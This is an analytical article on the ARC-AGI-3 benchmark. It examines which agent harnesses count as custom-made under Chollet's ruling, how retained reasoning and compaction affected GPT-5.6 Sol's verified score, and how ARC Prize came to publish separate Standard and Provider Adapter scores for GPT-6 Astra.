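Chollet kept the ban on custom harnesses and stated it more clearly. He loosened the rule on API settings that ARC Prize had been applying and had just defended. Settings no longer had to be identical across providers, as long as the tester disclosed the settings and the cost. This was compatible with the paper's principle, but it changed ARC Prize's practice and gave up some of the comparability that the common procedure was meant to protect.

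## Which harnesses count as made for the benchmark

Chollet's ban clearly covers a program that replays recorded solutions to the public games. Most ARC-AGI-3 harnesses are harder to classify because their makers combined general tools with help specific to these games.

### How a harness can supply part of the solution

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Duke University published every prompt they used, which makes their harness a good one to examine. They started with ordinary coding agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files, and added a text file that records every action and every board. Some of these files grew to more than 320,000 lines, far too long for the model to read in full, so it writes small programs to search them. To learn what opened a door forty moves ago, for example, it can look up the moment it opened.

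The official system prompt is five sentences long, and PRO-LONG's is about 30 lines. The longer prompt identifies ACTION1 as "up" and ACTION5 as "interact", and gives a colour name for each symbol on the board. It explains that a rise in the score means the player has cleared a level, and that most games have a step budget or timer that resets the level when it runs out. It also advises the model to look for connected regions of one colour, guess which are walls, goals or the player, and try only one or two actions at a time when testing a new idea.

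Some of this is harmless, because any player has to know how to submit a legal move, and ARC Prize itself publishes the grid size, the range of colour codes and the coordinate system. The warning about timers is different, because people at the test centre had to discover the timers by playing. That warning is the kind of format knowledge that Chollet's rule concerns, and it would help on hidden games as well as public ones.

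A harness can also do some of the planning. If it includes a search program that finds the shortest route through a maze, the model only has to describe the maze correctly. Other harnesses provide tools for building a working copy of the game. Such a copy is especially valuable under RHAE, which counts only moves in the real game, so mistakes the model makes in the copy don't lower its score.

Finally, the people running a harness can decide to retry games. GPT-5.5 with PRO-LONG averaged 41.2% over five runs, but its score rises to 60.1% if only the best run for each game counts. ARC Prize allowed its human testers one attempt per game, so a best-of-five score isn't comparable with the human baseline, no matter how general the harness is.

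It is often unclear whether the harness or the model deserves credit for a result. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness supplied a place to run code, and the model wrote its own software for each game. In the maze game tu93, it began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize still treats such a result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

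### What the Duke test showed

The same Duke team built the harness behind ARC Prize's main experimental evidence for the ban. That version let the model run Python code to retrieve information from its action history. The researchers developed it on three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and it solved all three in about as many actions as people needed.

This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game the researchers had not seen, a variant of TR87, but left it at 0% on another, BP35.

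BP35 may simply be a very hard game. Fox and colleagues list it among a few difficult games that accounted for most of the cost of their later tests. A harness from the company Symbolica, discussed below, had a similar split with the same model, scoring 69.2% on TR87 and 0.2% on BP35. If two teams' harnesses succeed and fail on the same games, differences between the games probably explain more of the gap in scores than overfitting does.

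The Duke team's approach, PRO-LONG, later did much better with a stronger model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 97.4% on the public set, counting the better result where the team ran a game twice. To average that over 25 games, the model must have scored at least 35% on each, including BP35.

ARC Prize chose the two games to illustrate what it called "extreme bimodal performance" and did not publish an average for the other games or the number of runs. Results from two games cannot show how often the harness would help on an unfamiliar game, or how it would do on tasks outside ARC-AGI-3. The test does support another of ARC Prize's conclusions. With the harness, the model scored 97.1% on one game from text boards sent through an API, so it can evidently read those boards, and poor perception can't explain its 0% on the same game without the harness.

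### The dispute over Agentica

Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published the day the benchmark launched, reports an unverified score of 36.08% on the public games with Opus 4.6. The model completed 7 of the 25 games, and the run cost $1,005.

Symbolica had used Agentica, its toolkit for building AI agents, to write a game-playing system called Arcgentica. Its main agent never interacts with the game directly and delegates work to four subagents, named Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver, which share a database of hypotheses and findings. The subagents return short summaries so that the main agent's context doesn't fill up with game frames.

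In the March exchange described earlier, this harness's makers called it general and Chollet pointed to its prompts. Other users in lairv's thread agreed with Chollet, and one wrote that "a ton of knowledge" about the tasks was built into the harness.

A developer who had worked on early versions of Agentica, but not on the ARC system, argued in its defence that the toolkit is general, but any program connecting it to a particular application has to be specific to that application. The developer added that the prompt, like any harness's prompt, should explain how best to use the tools.

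The two sides were partly talking about different software. Agentica can be a general toolkit even though Arcgentica, which was built with it, is a program for playing ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's rule applies to the software that ran in the test, which was Arcgentica. The rule would exclude it because of its purpose, even if its prompts contained no hints.

The developer's point about prompts is weaker. In a puzzle game the tools are the controls, so advice on how best to use them easily becomes advice on how to play, whereas advice on using a word processor's tools is separate from advice on what to write. Dividing the work into exploring, theorising, testing and solving is also a strategy for unfamiliar games, and people chose it before the model saw its first frame.

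### Schema and its executable models

Schema, released in July 2026, is a harder case. Its makers reported scoring 99% on the public set with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, in an announcement quoted by the Hacker News user westurner.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, explain how it works. The model writes a program, *P*, that is meant to behave like the game:

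$$(\hat{o}_{t+1},\, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t,\, o_t,\, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current frame, and $a_t$ is the model's candidate action. $z_t$ stores any earlier information the program needs, such as whether the player has already pressed a switch. The program uses these to predict the next frame, $\hat{o}_{t+1}$, and update its memory.

The harness then tests *P* by replaying every move made so far and comparing each prediction with what happened. In one example from the game LS20, the program predicted 138 of 139 moves correctly. It had no rule for a tile that changes the colour of the key the player is carrying, so it predicted that the key would stay orange when the key in fact turned blue. The model added the rule, and the revised program reproduced all 139 moves.

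Next, the model can search for a solution inside *P*. In the same level, breadth-first search, a standard search method, explored 795 different states and found a 15-step route to the goal without using any actions in the real game. The harness carries out such a plan one move at a time. If a frame differs from the prediction, the harness cancels the remaining moves and returns control to the model.

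These tools do a substantial part of the work. Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest public games:

| Version of Schema | Score on ten hard games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written as prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No checking of predictions during a plan | 52.4% |

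The July scores also benefited from a rule for rerunning games, which *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes in its comparison of rival harnesses. Schema's makers ran every game with Opus 4.8 first, reran any game that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and kept the higher of the two scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they used its second-highest reasoning effort first and its highest for the reruns.

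Lehmann and colleagues point out that a rerun under this rule can raise a game's score but never lower it. If a model scores 100% on a game half the time and 50% the other half, its average is 75%. If the tester reruns the game once after a low score and keeps the better result, the expected score rises to 87.5%, although the model has not improved.

The rule seems to have mattered less in practice than one might fear. In September, Zeng and colleagues published scores that each used a single model and setting throughout: 99.2% with Fable 5, 96.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort and 86.1% with Opus 4.8. They may have improved the harness in the meantime, but scores near 100% clearly don't require selective reruns.

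Whether Schema is "custom-made to solve the benchmark" depends partly on the version. Its makers launched it in July with a score of about 99% on ARC-AGI-3 in the title, which suggests the benchmark was at least the main target. By September, they were presenting it as a general design for unfamiliar environments, with a small adapter for each benchmark, and had tested it on two other benchmarks.

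DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort won all 21 public games with Schema and 19 with a basic harness. At medium effort, it won 19 with Schema and 11 with the basic harness. In MazeBench, a large three-dimensional world of puzzles, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema after 20,673 actions, compared with 23 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

DiG-bench came out in August, after Schema's launch, so Schema's makers cannot have designed the original version around it. This is decent evidence that the method is useful beyond ARC-AGI-3. But all three benchmarks reward a player for discovering hidden rules in a small, artificial world, so they don't show that Schema would help with other kinds of tasks, such as office work.

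### NVIDIA's result and general coding agents

In August 2026, NVIDIA reported a perfect score with AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), an agent it had originally built to optimise low-level programs for its chips. In one project, AVO worked for seven days and explored more than 500 ideas. It has a persistent memory and a supervisor that intervenes when the main agent gets stuck.

With Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the 25 public games and completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA says it did not test AVO on the Semi-Private or fully private games. It also cautions against attributing the difference between this score and ARC Prize's 30% for Opus 5 to AVO, since the reasoning effort and test setup also differed.

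NVIDIA says it kept the agent unchanged and replaced only the tools that connect it to the task. The model received a list of available actions with no description of the rules or goals. But NVIDIA based parts of this interface on VISTA, another harness that people had already used to complete the public games. AVO is therefore a general agent with an interface informed by work on the benchmark. Chollet's wording doesn't specify whether the agent or the interface determines if a harness counts as made for the benchmark.

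A similar claim comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The company describes its harness as the same minimal one that developers use in their products every day. A vendor has an obvious interest in this description, but the idea is plausible, because even ordinary coding agents do well on the public games. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort:

| Setup | Score on the public games | Tested by |
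|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's two API settings | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Codex | 62.3% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Schema | 96.7% | Zeng and colleagues |

The comparison is rough, since two teams ran the tests and each had reasons to favour its own setup. Still, Codex was not made for ARC-AGI-3, and it scored 24 points higher than the two settings alone. Codex also uses both settings, so the additional gain probably comes from its ability to keep files and run code. An ablation by Fox and colleagues supports this. When they gave GPT-5.5 the PRO-LONG log and only let it read files, it scored 23.1%. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%.

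The success of such different systems suggests that no single strategy is essential. Tycho, Lehmann and colleagues' harness, makes it optional for the model to write a copy of the game, while AVO has no special tools for this. With Opus 5, both complete all 183 levels in almost the same number of actions. In an update with newer models, Lehmann and colleagues found that four versions of Tycho, including one without any model of the game, each averaged at least 98.68% on the public set. The choice of harness now affects the number of actions and the cost more than the score.

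### Should the hidden games decide?

Critics of the ban have argued that ARC Prize should test custom harnesses on its 110 unpublished games instead of excluding them. A harness tuned too closely to the public games will deservedly score low on the hidden ones. If a harness does well, its makers have found a method that works on games they have never seen, and excluding it looks arbitrary.

ARC Prize answers in *ARC-AGI-3* that the benchmark is supposed to measure the general intelligence of AI models, not the human intelligence that went into a system designed for the games. Suppose two models both score 90% on the hidden games, but one needed Schema's replay checks and search tools to do it. The scores would be accurate for the two systems but misleading as a comparison of the models.

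The argument about credit is a good reason for a separate leaderboard, and it doesn't depend on whether harnesses transfer. A harness could work on every hidden game and still do part of the work the model is supposed to do. ARC Prize also argues that engineered harnesses don't transfer, but the Duke test offers little support for that claim, and Schema's results on DiG-bench count against it.

Engineers contribute on both sides of the API, so the API boundary doesn't reliably show how much human ingenuity lies behind a score. OpenAI's staff designed compaction, and a lab can train a model on thousands of similar games, but a score counts as the model's own if this work happened before the request reached the API. A tester who supplies only a place to run Python contributes hardly any insight into the games, yet ARC Prize attributes the result partly to the tools. The boundary is still practical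 because outsiders can see what testers add on their side of it.

Outside teams cannot settle the argument with their own tests because ARC Prize does not release the hidden games for general research. Schema, Tycho and AVO all got their near-perfect scores on public games that had been available for months. Lehmann and colleagues describe using feedback from earlier runs to improve their harness. That is normal engineering, but it means their public score can't show how well the harness would do on games not used to develop it.

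ARC Prize tests purpose-built systems on unpublished games in its annual competition. First place in the competition's first ARC-AGI-3 milestone went to The Duck, a system by the research group Tufa Labs (ARC Prize, 2026). The Duck has a small open-source model write and run Python as it plays, and ARC Prize compared it to the Duke harness. The competition therefore already does part of what the critics propose, but not for the leading commercial models.

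### Applying the ruling to particular cases

Chollet's wording does not settle the status of general agent software such as Codex and Claude Code, and it may not settle AVO's either. Schema's July version looks custom-made, but the case for excluding it is weaker if it is now a general tool with a thin adapter.

Some providers run a code interpreter on their own servers and let any API customer turn it on. Chollet's wording seems to allow these interpreters, since nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize's technical paper rules out giving models tools in official tests, and Chollet did not explain whether a tool that customers can switch on counts as a setting. The answer matters because the ability to run code raised scores substantially in PRO-LONG.

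| Case | Made to solve ARC-AGI-3? | Knowledge of the format that helps play? | General API setting open to all? | Under Chollet's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Compaction | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Symbolica's Agentica system for ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes, according to Chollet | No | Barred |
| PRO-LONG | Partly; also tested on the game NetHack | Yes, in its prompt | No | Barred |
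| Schema, July version | Probably | Unclear | No | Probably barred |
| Schema as a general tool with adapters | Disputed | Unclear | No | **Undecided** |
| NVIDIA's AVO | Agent no, interface yes | No rules or goals given | No | **Undecided** |
| Codex or Claude Code without hints | No | No | No | **Undecided** |
| Code interpreter offered through a provider's API | No | No | Yes, if a tool counts as a setting | **Undecided**; ARC Prize's ban on tools points the other way |
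| Code interpreter on the tester's computer | No | No | No | **Undecided**; ARC Prize's ban on tools would exclude it |

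## What the ruling meant for GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score

Chollet's wording clearly allows retained reasoning and compaction, but ARC Prize's official run of GPT-5.6 Sol used neither. His ruling therefore called into question a score that ARC Prize had published three weeks earlier. It also raised doubts about whether Sol was as far behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the leaderboard suggested.

### The two verified scores

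In the verified result of 9 July 2026, Sol scored 7.78% on the Semi-Private games at max, its highest reasoning effort. This is the only ARC-AGI-3 score ARC Prize lists for the GPT-5.6 family, which also includes two smaller versions, Terra and Luna. An updated Luna from 30 July has scores on the two older benchmarks but not on ARC-AGI-3.

The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called Sol's 7.8% score "scandalously bad and scandalously good". It was low compared with human players but high compared with other models. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, and the previous record was 1.5%, set by Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Sol was also the first verified frontier model to solve a whole game. The full evaluation at max effort cost close to $20,000.

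Some of the improvement over GPT-5.5 may have come from a change in the test. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize rewrote its system prompt around the time of the Opus 4.8 test to explicitly invite models to carry information forward with each action. GPT-5.5 was presumably tested with the old prompt. A similar invitation helped Gemini 3.8 Flash considerably in Lencevicius's tests, although the harness used there summarised old messages, while ARC Prize's deleted them.

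ARC Prize analyzed Sol's run and found, in a passage Alberto quotes, that the model almost always worked out a game's core mechanics. Its losses came from planning and execution. As the chain of inference got longer, Sol failed to combine what it had learned into a working plan. Alberto thought that execution at this level was mostly a matter of memory and planning, though the failures could also reflect a limit on the model's reasoning. He predicted that reaching 50% would depend more on scaffolding, the software around the model, than on greater intelligence. OpenAI's later experiment supported his view on the public games, where the same model did much better once it could remember its plans.

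Sol held the record for fifteen days. On 24 July, Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the Semi-Private games, nearly four times Sol's score. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort, the one level it had time for before publication, and did not test the max setting. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a weak result on one game could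 be an isolated regression, and Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness too. The exchange doesn't settle how much of the 30.16% score reflects general reasoning and how much practice on similar puzzles.

### What follows from the ruling

If testers may use the two settings and the official run lacked them, 7.8% understates what Sol could have scored under permitted conditions. This assumes that the settings also help on the Semi-Private games, though OpenAI tested them only on the public ones. The assumption is safe because a model that forgets a rule wastes moves in any game of this kind, and because ARC Prize later measured a large gain on the Semi-Private games when it gave GPT-6 Astra similar features.

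The Decoder interpreted Chollet's remarks as, in effect, a concession that ARC Prize's score "put OpenAI at a disadvantage". In the remarks it quoted, Chollet did not mention the 7.8%, call it wrong, or say that Anthropic had received better treatment.

The official harness put OpenAI at a disadvantage only if it lowered Sol's score more than its rivals' scores. If it halved every model's score, all the scores would understate what the models can do, but their order would stay the same. Chollet's distinction between settings and custom harnesses doesn't address whether the harness affected Sol more than its rivals.

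He also permitted the settings without requiring them, so ARC Prize's run complied with his ruling. The 7.78% score is still correct for Sol when the model has to rely on its visible notes, but it is poor evidence of how well Sol plays these games with the memory that OpenAI's customers can give it.

### Which API ARC Prize used

The Decoder's main concern about fairness was that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Claude's API already offered. The outlet argued that this would make the comparison unfair to OpenAI.

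The published accounts don't establish which interface ARC Prize used. OpenAI's advice to avoid its "legacy Chat Completions API" suggests that ARC Prize had used that one, but OpenAI never says so. ARC Prize's guide to its testing tool tells users to supply an OpenAI key and choose a model configuration, but doesn't name the interface the tool calls.

Which API ARC Prize used probably matters less than what its harness sent through it. If the harness had used the Responses API but passed back only Sol's visible replies, without linking each request to the last, Sol would still have lost its reasoning. Claude's API could also offer a memory feature that the harness never switched on. The two models were treated unequally only if Opus 5 kept something during its run that Sol lost.

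Sol and Opus 5 most likely both ran without their earlier private reasoning. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying official scores use no provider-specific settings, which would also rule out special memory features for Claude. Lencevicius's description of the harness from September, which sent only visible text back to Gemini, fits that statement.

Equal treatment could still have hurt Sol more than other models, since OpenAI's training did little to prepare it to write its plans in its replies. When a harness keeps only a model's replies, a model that writes out its theories there in full loses less. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated its tasks into algebraic notation, which no model had done before in ARC Prize's tests. If Opus 5 put this notation in its visible replies, the official harness would have carried it forward.

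Sol sometimes left itself useful notes too. In a passage Alberto quotes from the game LP85, it wrote that two horizontal tracks moved independently and that it could park one tile out of the way, then gave its next click. The harness would have kept a note like this until deleting it as one of the oldest messages, so the memory rules can't explain all of Sol's failures. To find out whether the rules hurt Sol more than Opus 5, someone would have to run both models on the same games, with and without each provider's memory features.

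### Why 38.3% cannot be set beside 30.16%

The Decoder presented OpenAI's result as "beating Opus 5's 30.2 percent". OpenAI's own post doesn't mention Opus 5. The two scores come from different games, different setups and different levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Games | Setup | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-Private | Official harness | Max | 7.78% |
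| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-Private | ARC Prize's standardised setup | High | 30.16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official harness | Max | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Two API settings | Max | 38.3% |

The first two rows are fairly comparable, apart from the difference in effort, and the last two can be compared with each other. But the 38.3% and 30.16% scores come from different games and different setups, so the eight-point gap between them isn't reliable evidence of which model is better.

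ARC Prize reports which public games Opus 5 solved but not its overall percentage. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 played four of its five newly solved games at or above human level. If that means it scored close to 100% on each, those four games alone contribute about 16 points to its average over the 25 public games. Opus 5 was therefore probably ahead of Sol's 13.3% on the public games as well, when neither model had extra settings. The available figures don't show whether it scored above or below 38.3%.

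It is also unclear how a public score translates into a Semi-Private one. In its current policy, ARC Prize expects Semi-Private scores to be higher than public ones, but Sol's Semi-Private score with the official harness was lower. ARC Prize's technical paper described the private games as harder, as does *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a page by the software company Agno about its own agents.

Sol's results don't refute the policy's description of the two sets' relative difficulty, which could be right for most models even if it is wrong for Sol. OpenAI reported the public score and ARC Prize measured the Semi-Private one, so chance and small differences in procedure could explain some of the 5.5-point gap. Sol may also have seen discussions of the public games in its training data, and ARC Prize treats the gap between the two sets as a possible sign of overfitting.

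Under the same policy, when ARC Prize verifies an outside team's ARC-AGI-3 submission, it accepts the score if the public and Semi-Private results are within 15 percentage points of each other. By that standard, a public score of 38.3% would be consistent with any Semi-Private score from 23.3% to 53.3%, which includes Opus 5's 30.16%.

### Two calculations with opposite results

It is tempting to apply OpenAI's improvement on the public games to Sol's verified score. There are two obvious ways to do it. One multiplies 7.78% by the ratio of OpenAI's two scores:

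$$7.78 \times \frac{38.3}{13.3} \approx 22.4$$

The other adds the difference between them:

$$7.78 + (38.3 - 13.3) \approx 32.8$$

The first calculation puts Sol well behind Opus 5, and the second puts it slightly ahead. To match Opus 5 on the Semi-Private games, Sol would have needed 3.9 times its official score, an increase of about 22 points. OpenAI's improvement on the public games was larger in points, at 25, but it only multiplied the score by 2.9.

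Neither 22.4% nor 32.8% is an estimate of what Sol would have scored. Multiplying to get 22.4% assumes that the settings raise any score by the same factor, while adding to get 32.8% assumes that they raise it by the same number of points. The scoring formula gives no reason to expect either.

The overall gain from better memory depends on how many games the model starts well but then fails because it forgets what it learned. If it never works out how to complete level 1 of a five-level game, it may still score zero even if it remembers its failed ideas. In another five-level game, it might complete two levels efficiently and then forget a rule it needs for the third. Completing two levels can earn at most 3/15, or 20%, because later levels carry more weight. If better memory takes the model through level 4, the maximum rises to 10/15, or about 67%.

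ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set and gives just a total for the others, according to the dataset page *ARC-AGI-3* from Stanford's AIMS Lab. Readers can see where Sol got stuck in the public games, but nobody outside ARC Prize can tell whether, or how often, it got stuck in the same way in the Semi-Private games.

Chance would also matter if the true result were close to 32.8%. Each verified score comes from one run, and a 40-point swing on one of 55 games moves the total by about 0.7 points. Four such swings in the same direction would be enough to erase a 2.6-point lead over Opus 5. The 22-point gap between the two verified scores is far too large to be explained by chance.

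Even a verified score for Sol with both settings would have left the comparison with Opus 5 uneven. Chollet's ruling applies to every provider, so Anthropic could have asked for its own general-purpose memory features, and ARC Prize could have tested Opus 5 at max effort. Opus 5 clearly had room to improve with a different setup. Strands Agents and NVIDIA both reported perfect or nearly perfect public scores for it, although they used full agents that go well beyond API settings. The verified ranking puts Opus 5 first under ARC Prize's common procedure, but the order is unknown when both models use permitted settings.

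### Whether ARC Prize revised the score

ARC Prize appears never to have retested Sol with the two settings. Its results table, whose latest entry dates from 20 November 2026, still lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. For GPT-6, the table gives the higher of two scores, which came from the setup with the provider's memory features. If ARC Prize had run Sol the same way and got a better score, the table would probably include it. The 96.37% listed on 29 September is for GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model.

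When ARC Prize introduced the second setup in September, it promised to report both kinds of result "going forward" and announced no retests of older models. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now sorts results into those where the model keeps only the notes it chooses and those where the provider's features preserve its reasoning and condense the conversation. Sol's July run had neither feature, so it belongs in the first group.

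When ARC Prize rewrote the system prompt for Opus 4.8, it kept the old scores of the six models it had already tested, because retesting them would have cost an estimated $40,000 in API calls. The leaderboard that ranked Sol in July therefore already contained scores from two different prompts.

Cost may have been an obstacle for Sol as well. ARC Prize's policy caps a Semi-Private run at $10,000, about half of what Alberto reported for Sol's full evaluation, which may have included the public games. Compaction and retained reasoning might have made a second run cheaper, because they cut Sol's output tokens to a sixth on the public games. The cap was also evidently flexible, since every run of GPT-6 Astra that ARC Prize published in September cost more than $10,000.

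ARC Prize's policy contains another reason for leaving the score alone. It tells providers that its evaluations are not "an iterative development tool" and that they should not expect repeated rounds of optimisation based on its feedback. If a company could ask for a new run whenever it found a better setting, it would get several attempts at games that are supposed to stay unfamiliar, and each attempt would expose them to its API again. This objection is weaker in Sol's case, since the settings were already available and ARC Prize had discussed compaction with OpenAI before the dispute. But OpenAI could not run the test itself without access to the hidden games, and five weeks after its post it had a new model that ARC Prize tested both ways.

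## How ARC Prize turned the distinction into two published scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results. The Standard harness leaves out every provider's memory features, as July's official harness did. The Provider Adapter harness uses them, including the two that Chollet had accepted in July. Astra's best score on the Semi-Private games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

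### The question each harness answers

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game, but has to decide what to write down for later turns. ARC Prize uses this harness to compare models under identical conditions. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 this way.

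Astra's notes are an example of good note-taking. In the game s5i5, the model wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes to mechanisms of two colours. In wa30, it recorded the turn number, its coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar shorthand from other models, but found Astra's more precise and denser. Notes this short are also easy to repeat, which matters if the harness will eventually delete the message that contains them.

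The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model plays when it uses the context-management features its provider designed for it. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction.

This was a clear change from July, when ARC Prize responded to OpenAI by defending official scores without provider-specific settings, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize now promised to publish both kinds of result for future models. Its testing policy is less firm: ARC Prize says only that it "may report" results from the two harnesses, though it promises to keep them separate and label them. It also promises to explain why it has left out a reasoning level, but doesn't promise to explain a missing harness.

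### Continuity with July's official harness

Comparisons over time depend on whether the Standard harness is the July harness under a new name. ARC Prize called it "our Standard harness" in September and announced no change to it. The published descriptions of the two harnesses also match closely. The September details below come from Lencevicius's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| | Official harness, July | Standard harness, September |
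|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Discarded after each action | Not sent back to the model |
| Visible replies | Carried forward | Carried forward |
| Long conversations | Oldest messages deleted beyond 175,000 characters | Oldest messages deleted beyond 175,000 characters |
| Invitation to take notes | Probably included | Included |

The July entry for the invitation includes the word "probably" because ARC Prize added it around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, before Sol's run.

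Matching memory rules don't prove that the code is identical. ARC Prize's documentation for its testing tool covers the supported providers and the action format, but doesn't name the two harnesses. ARC Prize could have changed a smaller detail between July and September, such as how the tool retries an invalid reply, without a reader of the scores noticing.

A detail that small is unlikely to explain much of the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. It is reasonable to treat those scores and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% as one series, but differences of a few points call for more caution.

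### GPT-6 Astra's results

ARC Prize ran Astra on the Semi-Private games at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. ARC Prize published these scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
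| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the Standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. With the adapter, they all fall between 96.7% and 99.9%. The 99.9% is the best of six runs, but it is only 1.6 points above their average of 98.3%.

A score that high means that Astra finished every level of every game. The results table gives it more exactly as 99.95%, so across all 55 Semi-Private games the model lost a total of about 2.75 percentage points. If a model completes all but the last level of a game with *n* levels, the scoring formula takes away at least this share of the game score:

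$$1 - \frac{W_{n-1}}{W_n} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

For a game with ten levels, the most in any public game, this comes to 18%. Astra would therefore have lost far more from a single unfinished level than it lost in all the games together.

In the max run with the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. RHAE can't show how far Astra beat the baseline, because the formula gives almost no extra credit for doing so.

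OpenAI's July experiment didn't show which of the two settings does more, but the bottom row of the table offers some evidence. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should produce no private reasoning for the adapter to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from compaction, or from some other difference in how the two harnesses handle a long conversation. This fits Lencevicius's finding that summaries helped Gemini 3.8 Flash much more than deletion did, even when the harness discarded the model's reasoning. Compaction may not explain most of the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, which is a weaker model and may have depended more on its earlier reasoning.

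Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning on the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, and each score comes from a single run. A possible explanation is that the Standard harness keeps only what the model writes in its replies. With no reasoning, Astra may have worked through more of the problem in those replies. At low effort, it may have done that work in its private reasoning instead, which the harness discarded.

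The adapter cost between 34% and 60% less, depending on the reasoning level. ARC Prize also compared the harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both. On these, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. They make up about a third of the 480 possible combinations, which include both public and Semi-Private games. Excluding failures keeps runs that ended early from being counted as efficient, but it also limits the comparison to games that Astra could solve without the adapter.

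With the adapter, the cost also fell steadily as reasoning effort rose. Thinking longer uses more tokens per move, but a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request containing the conversation so far. That is probably why the max run was the cheapest.

Human testers were far cheaper than Astra's 99.9% run, which cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid the testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

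### Runs above the $10,000 cap

Each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a Semi-Private run, and together they cost about $358,500. ARC Prize still states on its leaderboard page that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception in its Astra announcement, its policy or its leaderboard notes. It may have spent much less than the published amounts, since under its policy it calculates costs from retail prices and accepts free API credits from AI labs. It may also have changed its criteria for selecting models, which the policy allows at any time.

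The runs cost so much partly because of Astra's price. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol. At Sol's prices, the six adapter runs would have cost about $6,900 to $9,400 each, all within the cap. The six Standard runs would have cost about $10,400 to $19,900 each, still over the cap.

Strictly enforcing the $10,000 limit would have made the scores reflect OpenAI's prices as much as Astra's ability. ARC Prize marks tasks as incorrect when a model doesn't produce complete results, according to its leaderboard notes. If it had stopped each run at $10,000 and treated unplayed games the same way, Astra's best runs would have scored about 53% with the adapter and 24% with the Standard harness, assuming every game cost the same.

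An unexplained exception is also unsatisfactory, because other providers can't tell whether they would get one. The results table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for several strong models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Cost may not be the reason, but outsiders can't rule it out while the published cap differs from the one ARC Prize applies.

### The adapter and Chollet's July conditions

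Astra's adapter meets the conditions Chollet set in July: it uses general-purpose features, they are open to all API users, and the settings and cost are reported. Even TNW, which criticised how OpenAI presented the score, accepts that any developer can call these documented features.

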